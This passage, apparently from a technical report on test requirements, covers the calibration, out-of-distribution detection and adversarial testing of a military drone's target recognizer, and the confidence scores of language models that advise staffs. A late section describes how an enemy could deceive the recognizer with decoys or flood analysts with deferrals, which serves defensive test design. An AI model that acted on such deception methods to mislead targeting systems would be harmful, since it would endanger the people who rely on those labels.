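Band $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ labels. A share $a_b$ of the labels in the band are correct, and their average score is $c_b$. For the drone, the sum is $(100 \times 8 + 80 \times 1 + 220 \times 0.1)/400$, or about 2.3 points.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) uses a different formula, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, giving more weight to large gaps. On the same 400 labels, the result is 4.0 points. A contract that limits "calibration error" to 3% therefore has to name the formula, because this recognizer passes under the first formula and fails under the second. Neither figure shows that one band is off by 8 points, so the contract should also limit the gap in each band.

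The Brier score, the measure of squared error used earlier for forecasts, combines calibration with usefulness. For a group of labels that all have the score $s$, a share $q$ of which are correct, it equals

$$(s-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is small when the scores separate the labels into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. If every label had its band's average score, the drone's Brier score would be 0.064, with only 0.002 of that from miscalibration. A constant score of 0.92 has no calibration error on these labels, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.074. A program needs both measures because the 8-point gap adds little to the Brier score, while the ECE alone would rank the constant score above the drone's scores, even though a constant can't separate right labels from wrong ones.

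These calculations check only the probability given to the winning label. Kumar and colleagues also define a version that checks the probability given to each class. The fuller message suggested earlier needs this check because it also lists the alternatives to the winning label. To test a reported 4% chance that a vehicle is civilian, testers would gather all the vehicles given about that probability and count how many were civilian.

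### What an average hides

Suppose a recognizer gives every label a score of 0.90. Testers try it on 600 vehicles in the desert and 100 in the snow. It labels 570 of the desert vehicles correctly (95%) but only 60 of the snow vehicles (60%). Overall, 630 of the 700 labels are correct (90%), which matches the score, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

The scores are 5 points too low in desert and 30 points too high in snow. A unit that moves to a snowy front would expect 10 wrong labels in every 100 and get 40. If testers measured the size of the gap in each terrain before averaging, they would get 8.6 points instead of zero.

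Testers have to separate the results by terrain to find the problem, so someone has to suspect beforehand that terrain matters. A larger test set with the same mix of terrain would not reveal it, and neither would narrower score bands, because every label has the same score.

### Random gaps in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated recognizer will usually show a gap between its confidence scores and its accuracy in a small test, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. If 100 labels all have a score of 0.90, the share that are correct will differ from 90% by about 2.4 percentage points on average. On these labels, a perfectly calibrated recognizer would fail a requirement for expected calibration error (ECE) below 2% about 62% of the time.

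The average random gap shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. With 400 labels it is 1.2 percentage points, and reducing it to half a point takes about 2,300 labels. The earlier example requirement, which allowed a gap of 0.05 in each score band, also needs a minimum number of labels. With 100 labels at a score of 0.50, a perfectly calibrated recognizer would exceed that limit 27% of the time.

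Testers can subtract the part of the gap that chance would be expected to produce. For $n$ labels with score $s$, of which a share $\hat{y}$ are correct, Kumar and colleagues study this estimate of the squared gap, which comes from weather forecasting:

$$(s-\hat{y})^2 - \frac{\hat{y}(1-\hat{y})}{n-1}$$

If 80 of 100 labels scored 0.90 are correct, the raw gap is 10 points and the corrected gap is 9.2. If 87 are correct, the raw gap is 3 points, but the corrected value is slightly below zero, so there is no sign of miscalibration. The correction also makes the number of labels needed grow more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of bands rather than roughly in proportion to it, so nine times as many bands need about three times as many labels.

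### How many cases a high score needs

A score of 0.99 implies an error rate of 1%, and checking such a low rate takes many cases. If testers check $n$ independent labels and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most $r$ when

$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 labels without a mistake. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The desert and snow example shows why testers need that many in each condition that matters. For six conditions, the total is 1,794 labels for the 1% rate and 17,970 for the 0.1% rate.

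This test often fails good systems. A recognizer with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 labels without a mistake only about 22% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, its true error rate would have to be about 0.035%, or one mistake in 2,800 labels. A larger test that allows a few mistakes gives the same protection against a bad system and is fairer to a good one:

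| Labels checked | Mistakes allowed | Chance of passing with a true error rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% |
| 1,950 | 12 | 81% |

Even the largest of these tests is hard to pass repeatedly. A recognizer with an error rate of 0.5% in all six conditions would pass all six tests only 29% of the time. A program can accept that, pay for more data, or ask the developer for a recognizer whose error rate is well below the limit, but it should choose before seeing which conditions failed.

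### Errors that the bands conceal

Random variation tends to make calibration look worse than it is. Sorting scores into bands can have the opposite effect, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a band. Suppose a band from 0.90 to 1.00 contains 50 labels scored 0.92, all of them correct, and 50 scored 0.98, of which 45 are correct. The average score is 0.95 and 95% of the labels are correct, so the band shows no gap, even though the scores are 8 points too low for the first group and 8 points too high for the second.

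Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from random variation, the error measured in bands can never exceed the true error and can be far below it. For any set of bands, they can construct a case in which the measured error is zero and the true error is at least 49 points. They also found an underestimate in practice when they tested an image recognizer on 25,000 images. Its scores had already been adjusted with a correction developers usually apply. With 15 bands, the measured error was about 2 points, but using more bands showed that the true error was at least twice that.

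More bands leave fewer labels in each, so random variation grows. Limiting the recognizer to a fixed list of scores lets testers group labels that have exactly the same score, so errors at different scores cannot cancel out. Gupta and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data, a recalibration method can guarantee calibration only if its scores come from such a list. Temperature scaling cannot offer this guarantee because it produces a continuous range of scores. Rounding to whole percentages, as the drone's display does, gives testers at most 99 values to check, although they still need enough labels at each value.

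ECE can also change sharply when the scores barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two kinds of input. To adapt the example to the drone, suppose half of the trucks on a road are of a type that is always military, and half are of a type that is always civilian. A recognizer that gives every truck a 50% chance of being military is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives 50.1% to the military type and 49.9% to the civilian type, its ECE jumps from zero to 49.9 percentage points, even though the new scores are slightly more informative.

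The problem remains with equal-width bands. With an odd number of bands, both scores fall in the middle one and the measured error is near zero, but with an even number, a boundary separates them and the error is near 50 points. Earlier studies that Błasiok and colleagues cite found that changing the number of bands could change which of two real models appeared better calibrated. A developer who can choose the bands after the test can therefore choose ones that make its model look better calibrated.

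Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far the scores would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In the truck example, that distance is only 0.1 points. The definition is sensible but hard to use directly. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for every large case. The number of samples needed to estimate the distance also grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, which makes estimating it infeasible for images.

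Błasiok and colleagues therefore recommend substitutes that approximately track the distance. One is Laplace kernel calibration error, which needs no bands because it compares pairs of labels and gives more weight to pairs with similar scores. A program can instead use bands, shift all their boundaries by the same random amount, and add the average band width to the result. With ten equal bands, that adds 10 points, so a 2-point limit would require bands narrower than 2 points.

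### Testing whether a gap is real

A statistical test can check whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is larger than chance would explain. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents one such test. The software computes a corrected gap from the real results, then simulates thousands of test sets in which the scores are exactly right. In each simulation, it randomly marks every label correct or wrong, using the label's score as the probability that it is correct. If the real gap is larger than in 95% of the simulations, the test rejects the claim that the scores are calibrated. The software repeats this with the scores grouped into 2, 4, 8 and more bands, and applies a stricter limit each time so that the repeats do not cause extra false alarms.

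A model can fail the test despite having a lower ECE than one that passes. Lee and colleagues recalibrated several image recognizers in the same way and tested each on 8,000 images. One with an ECE of 0.62% failed, while another with 1.13% passed. Random variation and the choice of bands can outweigh such small differences, so the lower ECE was not evidence of better calibration.

Passing a statistical test of calibration does not prove that a recognizer is calibrated, as Lee and colleagues stress. Suppose labels scored 0.90 are correct only 85% of the time. A simple test on 100 of these labels would detect the problem only about a third of the time, if the test is set to wrongly reject a perfectly calibrated recognizer at most 5% of the time. The requirement "The scores shall pass a statistical test of calibration" is therefore a poor one, because a developer can improve the odds of passing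 by supplying less data.

The requirement should put the burden of proof on the developer, as the 299-label test does. For example, a test could require showing with 95% confidence that labels scored 0.90 are correct more than 85% of the time. Testers would need about 280 such labels to give a perfectly calibrated recognizer a four-in-five chance of passing. Raising the threshold from 85% to 88% would increase that number to about 1,550.

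Every test of this kind also assumes that the gap changes fairly smoothly as the score changes. Lee and colleagues prove that without such an assumption, no amount of data is enough. If the recognizer could be overconfident at 0.901, underconfident at 0.902 and so on, the best possible test would do no better than rejecting recognizers at random. Even with a reasonable smoothness assumption, halving the smallest error that the test can detect takes about 5.7 times as many labeled examples if testers check only the top-scoring class, and eight times as many if they check all three of the drone's classes together.

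### No guarantee for the vehicle on the screen

A commander would prefer a guarantee about one particular vehicle to an average over many. Barber (2020) proves in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that data alone cannot provide a useful guarantee of that kind.

Two hypothetical roads are seen through haze. On the first, every image has a 50% chance of showing a launcher. On the second, small details that nobody has identified determine whether an image shows a launcher, so the probability is 100% for half the images and 0% for the other half. Testers never see exactly the same image twice, so the labeled data from the two roads look the same, with launchers in about half the images. A range for the probability that is valid on both roads has to allow for 50% and also for 0% or 100%. By Barber's formula, a range that contains the true probability 90% of the time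 must be at least 90 percentage points wide on average in this example, however many images the testers collect.

The range can shrink if the same inputs recur often enough. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds that the number of distinct inputs must be small compared with the square of the sample size. For a million test images, that square is $10^{12}$, but a grayscale patch of 10 by 10 pixels can take more than $10^{240}$ forms.

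Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, looked for a compromise for methods that output sets of possible labels or values, as conformal prediction does. They required 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases, however the group is defined. They found that no method can do essentially better than guaranteeing 99.5% coverage overall, which usually requires sets too large to be useful. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still treats limits of this kind as fundamental.

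These proofs apply only to guarantees that make no assumptions about the data. Narrower ranges become possible if similar images have similar chances of showing a launcher. That assumption is plausible when haze thickens gradually, but less so when an opponent disguises launchers as trucks, because disguises make different things look alike. The proofs also do not rule out guarantees for a limited set of groups that testers define beforehand, and Barber and colleagues describe a method for this. A program can therefore check calibration in snow, at night or at long range, but not for each vehicle.

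### Why a proof about the network is not enough

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that software has a property for every input in a defined set. For a small enough network, engineers might prove that no slight change in brightness can switch the label on a particular image from "civilian vehicle" to "launcher", whereas a test could only sample such changes. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems presents formal methods as a complement to physical testing.

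Calibration is a different kind of property because it depends on the vehicles as well as the network. Lee and colleagues point out that it depends entirely on how scores and true labels occur together. Engineers could easily prove that the recognizer in the desert and snow example always gives a score of 0.90. The proof would hold in both places, but the labels would be right 95% of the time in one and 60% in the other. The network's code does not record how often a vehicle that looks like a launcher really is one, and that share can change overnight if the opponent moves its launchers.

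Verification is still worthwhile for the software around the score. Engineers could prove that the three class probabilities always add up to one, or that the screen never shows an invalid score as a number. They could also combine a proof about the network with an assumption about the vehicles it will classify, but only data from the field can support that assumption.

### A test plan

The test data must be independent of the developer. The Department of Defense manual for operational testing requires an independent test set that shares no instance with the data used in development. A "trusted agent", appointed with the test organizations, helps to maintain the set. This rule is too weak for video if testers read it literally, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different instances but show almost the same picture. The test plan should keep whole flights, and preferably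 whole locations and individual vehicles, out of the development data.

Testers can use synthetic images to look for weaknesses, but should base the calibration figures on real ones. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems suggests comparing the statistical patterns in synthetic and real data, which can reveal crude differences. But calibration also depends on the proportion of difficult cases, and whoever generates the synthetic images decides that proportion.

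Before testers run the recognizer on the test set, their plan should specify the conditions, the score bands, the formula and the number of mistakes allowed. For the drone, the conditions might be desert, forest and snow, each by day and by night. They should also include viewing angle, since the Air Force program that General Simpson described failed after a change of angle. Each added condition multiplies the data needed, so the drone program has to decide which combinations matter most to the mission. Testers can explore other groupings afterwards, but they should treat a surprising result as a reason to collect new data.

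Testers should count vehicles, not frames. A truck that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames, and 300 correct labels of one truck do not amount to the 299 independent cases that the arithmetic requires. If testers have $n$ images, with $m$ images of each vehicle, their evidence is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases, where $\rho$ measures how strongly errors on the same vehicle go together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Ten images each of 30 trucks, with a $\rho$ of 0.5, are worth about 55 cases instead of 300. The simplest rule is to count each vehicle once, using the label the drone would actually have sent. A test range that owns four launchers can film them in many conditions, but it still has evidence about only four launchers.

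Every model update requires a new test, including updates that only compress the network or adjust its scores. The manual notes that training can produce different models from the same data, so repeating the original training may not give the same scores. The manual also requires the program to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding.

Repeated tests give a bad model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a developer submits 14 versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, and a version passes if it makes no mistakes on 299 new labels. The chance that at least one passes is about 50%. If the program expects five attempts, it can keep the overall risk below 5% by requiring 459 labels without a mistake each time. Reusing the same images also lets developers learn from each failure what the test contains. The manual calls for the independent test set to grow over time, and the program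 should retire images whose results the developer has seen in detail.

A requirement based on this plan might read: "In each of the six listed conditions, testers shall check 1,950 different vehicles that the drone has labeled with a score of 0.99 or higher, and at most 12 of those labels shall be wrong." That comes to 11,700 vehicles for the highest scores alone, and the lower bands need their own limits. A program may be able to find enough civilian trucks, but it is unlikely to film 1,950 different launchers in snow.

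If the cases are not available, the program should make a weaker claim instead of assuming that results from the desert apply. If 59 different vehicles are labeled as launchers and every label is correct, testers can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such labels are correct. Until testers have more cases, the ground station could show "launcher, at least 95%" in snow and "launcher, 99%" in the desert.

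## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, degraded sensors and deception

A calibration test covers only the vehicles and conditions that testers include. Testers are least likely to have filmed launchers that are new, disguised or hard to see, which are the ones headquarters cares most about, so the drone's scores are least trustworthy for those launchers.

### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

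Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common kind of neural network becomes almost certain of its answers when inputs are extreme enough. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every raw score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outward in a straight line. Because the number of regions is finite, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there each raw score changes at a steady rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others grows without limit, and that score's softmax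 share approaches 100%. This can fail only if two classes have identical weights within a region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

Suppose the raw scores for the drone's three classes are 3, 2 and 1 times the distance along the line. The leading class's share rises from 67% at a distance of 1 to 99.3% at a distance of 5, although the evidence has not improved. With a temperature of 2, the share still reaches 99.3%, but at a distance of 10. A confidence threshold doesn't help either, because these inputs pass it easily.

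The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and their values cannot grow without limit. It does show that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall as inputs become less familiar, so developers have to add that property. Hein and colleagues did so by training networks to divide their confidence evenly among the possible classes when shown images of random noise, including the variations of each noise image that raised confidence most. This also lowered confidence on unrelated photographs, with little effect on accuracy.

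### How calibration changes in new conditions

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, studied more ordinary changes, distorting photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, whichever uncertainty method they used. Temperature scaling worked well for slight distortions but much less well for strong ones. On a separate set of advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Of the methods tested, ensembles were the least affected by these changes.

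However, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner later found in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) that several newer image models are underconfident on familiar images. Distortion tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so an underconfident model can become better calibrated as the images get worse.

Correcting the caution can remove this advantage. For one of the newer models, ConvNeXt, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error on familiar images from 9.4 percentage points to 1.6. But for another, EVA, the same correction raised the error by 3.4 points under the strongest distortions. An acceptance test using only familiar images would favor the recalibrated version of either model. The drone's test should therefore measure calibration on both familiar and altered images, before and after any correction.

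Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes in conditions, such as a different hospital scanner. Models built on a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of the pretrained models did best. Improving calibration in new conditions often made it worse in familiar ones, so a very tight limit on calibration error in familiar conditions could rule out the recognizer that would work better on a new front.

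None of this work used military images, and Hekler and colleagues found that results from web photographs carried over poorly to medical images. A program should test these methods on its own radar or infrared data before relying on them.

### When launchers are rarer than in the training data

Calibration can also fail when the proportion of launchers changes, even if every vehicle looks as it did in training. Suppose 18% of launchers and 2% of other vehicles have a certain appearance. Among 1,000 vehicles, half of them launchers, 90 launchers and 10 other vehicles will look this way, so a score of 90% is right. If only 50 of the 1,000 are launchers, 9 launchers and 19 other vehicles will look this way. The chance that such a vehicle is a launcher is then 32%, but the recognizer still outputs 90%.

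This situation is common, because developers often include extra examples of rare classes so that the software learns to recognize them. The correction follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p' = \frac{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi}}{p\,\dfrac{\pi'}{\pi} + (1-p)\,\dfrac{1-\pi'}{1-\pi}}$$

Here $p$ is the original score for "launcher", $\pi$ is the share of launchers in the developer's calibration data, and $\pi'$ is their share on the road below. With three classes, the software multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its local share to its original share, then divides each result by their sum.

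| Launchers among local vehicles | Corrected value of a 90% score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 2% | 16% |

If 5% of vehicles are launchers, the original score must be 99.4% for the corrected score to reach 90%. A program that sets its threshold on uncorrected scores may accept far more false launcher labels than intended.

The correction requires an estimate of the local share of launchers, and small differences in that estimate can change the corrected score substantially. The drone's own labels can provide the estimate. Suppose the recognizer labels 90% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles as launchers. If it labels 37 of 400 vehicles (9.25%) as launchers in one hour, the estimated share is (9.25 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 5%. But because of random variation, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, which puts the corrected score between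 16% and 44%. More hours of data narrow the range, provided the share stays the same and the recognizer's error rates still hold.

Intelligence reports are another source, but an analyst must check that they do not rest on the same drone's labels. Otherwise the drone's errors will look like independent confirmation. A requirement might read: "The ground station shall correct each score for the estimated local share of launchers and show the estimate and its date. If the estimate is more than 24 hours old, the ground station shall replace the score with 'Score not valid'."

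### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

The base-rate correction assumes that launchers still look like launchers. For a vehicle of an unknown type, the drone needs a separate detector. One common design compares each new image with the training images:

1. The developer runs the training images through the network and records the values in its last internal layer, just before the raw scores.
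2. The software measures how far each image's values are from those of its nearest neighbor, and sets a limit that only 1% of the images exceed.
3. In use, the drone flags any new image that is farther than this limit from every training image.

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

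Another measure is the false positive rate at 95% detection. Some researchers define it as the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Others define it as the share of unfamiliar images that get through when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. A contract has to specify which definition it uses. *TriScore* (2026) tested detectors on classes held out of four image collections. Three of the better detectors had average false positive rates of 48% to 50%, which is poor under either definition. Average AUROCs were around 83% to 85%.

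If the familiarity scores of familiar and unfamiliar vehicles follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 84% that flags 5% of familiar vehicles catches only about 41% of unfamiliar ones. If 10 of the drone's 400 vehicles were of an unknown type, the detector would catch about 4 of them and also flag about 20 familiar vehicles, so only about one flag in six would be right.

### Results on radar and infrared images

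*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023) reports similar figures for radar. Inkawhich, a researcher at the Air Force Research Laboratory, trained a recognizer on seven of ten vehicle types, with 25 labeled images of each, and tested whether it could flag the other three as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 84% for the three omitted types and 99.5% for random noise. Good results on noise or unrelated pictures therefore show little about how a detector will handle a new launcher.

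The network that produced those results had also been trained to divide its confidence evenly when shown unrelated radar images, mostly of ships. Without this step, the AUROC for noise was only 21%, so the network was usually more confident about noise than about vehicles it knew. For the missing vehicles, the extra training raised the AUROC only from 82% to 84%. An earlier version of the technique did better, nearly doubling detection performance in some settings (Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues, 2021, *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*).

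In the 2023 experiment, when the radar viewed known vehicles from 30 degrees above the horizontal instead of 17, their confidence scores fell into much the same range as those of unknown vehicles. A threshold strict enough to reject the unknown types would also reject most known vehicles at the new angle, while a looser one would let many unknown types through.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Navy and Air Force researchers Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) found that the inputs unfamiliar to a model are not necessarily the ones it misclassifies. They trained radar recognizers on simulated images with heavy added noise, used a nearest-neighbor detector to flag unfamiliar inputs among other images, and compared the flags with the accuracy of four of the recognizers.

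| Test images | Share flagged as unfamiliar | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar viewing angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, much higher viewing angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

At the higher angle, the recognizer with the most flags was also the most accurate, so the share of flagged images does not give the error rate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the detector cannot replace a measure of accuracy. Still, among real images from similar angles, accuracy was roughly 10 to 24 percentage points lower for flagged images than for the rest, so a flag is a reason to check the label.

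Changing the distance can degrade a detector as much as changing the angle. Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025), in *YOLOatr*, trained a detector on US Army infrared video of four vehicles at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometers. Its mean average precision, which combines how many vehicles it finds with how many of its reports are right, was 99.6% at those distances and 37.7% at 3 kilometers. The 99.6% is probably inflated, because the collection has one short video for each vehicle, distance and time of day, so the test frames came from the same videos as the training frames. Even so, the detector would be of little use for choosing targets half a kilometer beyond its training range.

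### A requirement for each problem

A single instruction to "detect unfamiliar inputs" would combine problems that need different checks and different responses. The figures below are again illustrative.

| Problem | What the drone checks | Example requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle type missing from training | How far the image is from the training images | On vehicle types that the developer has never seen, the drone shall report "Unfamiliar vehicle" at least 50% of the time. It shall do so for at most 5% of familiar vehicles. |
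| A known type in untested conditions | Viewing angle, distance, light and weather | If a listed condition is outside its tested limits, then the drone shall mark its scores invalid within 1 second. |
| A faulty sensor | The camera and its data | If dirt or dead pixels cover more than 10% of the picture, then the drone shall stop sending labels within 2 seconds and report "Camera fault". |

The 50% floor for unknown types is higher than the 41% estimated above, but it still allows half of them to receive an ordinary label. Headquarters should not treat the absence of a warning as evidence that a vehicle is familiar.

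The drone can detect some untested conditions without analyzing the image, by comparing its altitude, camera angle and distance from the vehicle with the limits in its test report. This check would catch the move from 2.5 to 3 kilometers, and probably the change of angle that caused the program General Simpson described to fail. It would miss changes that no instrument measures, such as an unfamiliar kind of terrain.

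Some sensor faults look like bad weather. A smear on the lens blurs vehicles much as haze does, but it stays in the same part of the picture when the camera turns. Testers should introduce such faults gradually as well as suddenly, since a monitor designed to detect abrupt changes may miss a lens that fogs up over half an hour. If several checks fail together, the drone should report the camera fault first, because a damaged picture can make every vehicle look unfamiliar.

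### Monitoring after fielding

Headquarters may never learn what most vehicles near a front line really were, so it cannot track the drone's accuracy directly. It can instead watch for changes in the average score, the share of vehicles in each class, the deferral rate and the share of images flagged as unfamiliar.

Suppose the drone normally flags 5% of its images, or 20 an hour, and the alarm limit is 33 flags an hour. If the detections are independent, the count will exceed the limit by chance in only about one hour in 500. If a new vehicle type doubled the usual rate to 40 an hour, the count would exceed it in most hours. Convoys will cause more false alarms than independent detections would, since a dozen similar trucks can trigger flags together, so the program should set the limit from trial flights.

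An alarm shows that something has changed, but the labels may still be as accurate as before. Checking the random sample of ten accepted labels an hour, suggested earlier, can help analysts find out. Over ten hours, they would expect to find two errors in 100 labels if the error rate were still 2%, or ten if it had risen to 10%.

The Department of Defense manual for operational testing requires a monitoring plan that identifies changes to the design or environment that may call for more testing. It also tells programs to list the measures they will need to re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change. For the drone, the following should trigger a retest:

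- a change to the recognizer, its thresholds, the camera or the processor
- a move to a region or season that testers have not covered
- a report that the enemy has fielded a new or modified launcher
- a sampled error rate above the agreed limit
- a rise in flags or deferrals that analysts cannot explain within a set time

Until the retest is complete, headquarters could require a second source for every launcher label. Without some precaution, it would be relying on scores it already has reason to doubt.

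Some software updates itself during use to adapt to changing conditions. Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested four such methods in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*. The methods had difficulty staying accurate on known classes while rejecting unknown ones, and they did not always keep unknown objects out of their updates. A drone using such a method might learn to treat a new launcher as a familiar truck.

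Updating from a small, carefully chosen set of local images is more promising. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Learning from the Deployment Environment* (Inkawhich, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that tens or hundreds of samples could greatly improve the detection of difficult unknown objects, but the results depended heavily on the rule for adding and removing samples. A program could allow such updates between flights, with each new version retested before use.

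### An enemy who tries to mislead the system

Unlike weather, an enemy can exploit the drone's weaknesses. It may try to make the drone give a wrong label a high confidence score. It may also try to make the drone defer so many cases that analysts cannot keep up, which can help the enemy even if the drone never sends a wrong label.

The earlier drone figures show how little spare review capacity there may be. An analyst who needs 20 seconds for each review can handle 180 deferrals an hour, and a threshold of 0.90 produces 100. If the enemy adds another 100 ambiguous objects an hour, the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After three hours, a new image waits 20 minutes for review, during which a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour travels 13 kilometers. Raising the threshold to 0.97 can make the drone harder to fool, but deferrals then fill the analyst's whole hour even without enemy interference,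 so any more deferrals add to the backlog.

Deception can also spoil the base-rate correction. If the enemy puts out decoys that look like launchers, the drone labels more vehicles as launchers, and the estimated local share of launchers rises. The correction then raises the decoys' scores when it should lower them. If the estimate rises suddenly, it should be checked with another kind of sensor before the ground station uses it.

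A specification that limits the number of deferrals must also state what happens to cases over the limit. For example, it could read, "The drone shall send at most 150 cases an hour for review. If more cases qualify, it shall store the others as 'Not assessed' and tell the analyst that it has reached the limit." The warning lets a commander add analysts or send another aircraft. If 200 cases qualify in an hour, 50 go unreviewed, and a real launcher may be among them. The drone should first send the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, then choose some of the others at random so that the enemy cannot predict which ones it will leave out. It could also group 30 similar objects in one field into a single case.

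The Department of Defense manual requires live-fire testing of these systems to include "counter-AI techniques", such as evasion (deliberately deceiving the system) and data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or test it). The department's guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends adversarial testing. A program still has to decide who plays the enemy, what they know and what counts as failure.

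The opposing team should be independent of the developer and have time to learn from its failed attempts. A team that gets one attempt, with a plan written weeks earlier, does not resemble an enemy that has watched the drone for months. Testers should count wrong labels with high scores and cases sent for review, because a developer could reduce either number by letting the other rise.

Passing such a test cannot support the kind of statistical claim that 299 correct labels can, because that claim assumes that future cases resemble a random sample of the tested ones, and an enemy looks for cases the testers missed. The requirement should therefore specify the testers' level of effort as well as the result: "An independent team shall have ten days to mislead the drone and shall see the results of each attempt. The drone shall give no more than two false launcher labels with a score of 0.90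 or higher, and shall stay within its deferral limit." The program should repeat the test with a different team after each major update and whenever intelligence suggests that the enemy has changed its methods.

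## Language models that advise staffs

The headquarters that receives the drone's labels also receives patrol reports, intercepted messages and satellite images. Military staffs use language models to summarize such material and propose options. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax function gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next.

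An officer might ask a summarizing tool where an enemy launcher battery was at noon. The drone's recognizer chooses among three classes, but the tool can reply with any place name, real or invented, in any wording, so a threshold on class probabilities does not work for the tool. The US manual for operational testing excludes generative AI, so a program that buys such a tool has to write its own test.

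### Three ways to get a confidence score

The developer can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, but the product measures how likely the model was to produce that exact wording, not how likely the statement is to be true. "The battery is at the bridge" and "It is next to the bridge" mean the same thing, but the model splits the probability between them.

Token probabilities work best when the whole answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on such questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning.

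The tool can also ask the model how confident it is. The model generates its reply as text, and the confidence it states may not match the probabilities behind its answer. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarizes research that found stated confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. In one study it cites, the stated scores were almost always near the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong.

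*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared methods of estimating uncertainty on 80 models and got its best results from hedging words in the answers, ahead of stated percentages and token probabilities. The estimates were also better on reasoning tasks than on knowledge-heavy ones. A program can't assume that any one method will work on its own questions.

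A third method measures consistency by asking the same question several times and counting how many answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for one researcher's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different wrong dates, so a consistency check would have exposed the guessing. The same model also counted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" ten times and got 2 or 3 each time, when the answer is 1. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that a model can be confidently wrong. If a mistaken patrol report puts the battery at the bridge, all ten answers may repeat the mistake.

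None of these methods can score a proposed option, because an option such as "Strike the bridge first" is not true or false in the way a label is and so has no probability of being correct. A requirement can still cover the facts the option depends on.

### What "likely" means to a model

A summarizing tool has to interpret other people's expressions of uncertainty and write its own. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that models assigned to 17 probability words with those from a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5's estimates differed significantly from people's on 11 of the words, and GPT-4's on 12. For "likely", GPT-4's median was 15 percentage points from the human median. The models' estimates agreed with people's for "almost certain" and "about even".

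Those models are old, but newer ones have a similar fault. Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions of probability. The models ranked them in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher probabilities. "Possible" averaged about 51%, compared with 37% for people. Asking for an explanation made each model more consistent but increased the differences between models, so replacing one model with another could change what a summary means.

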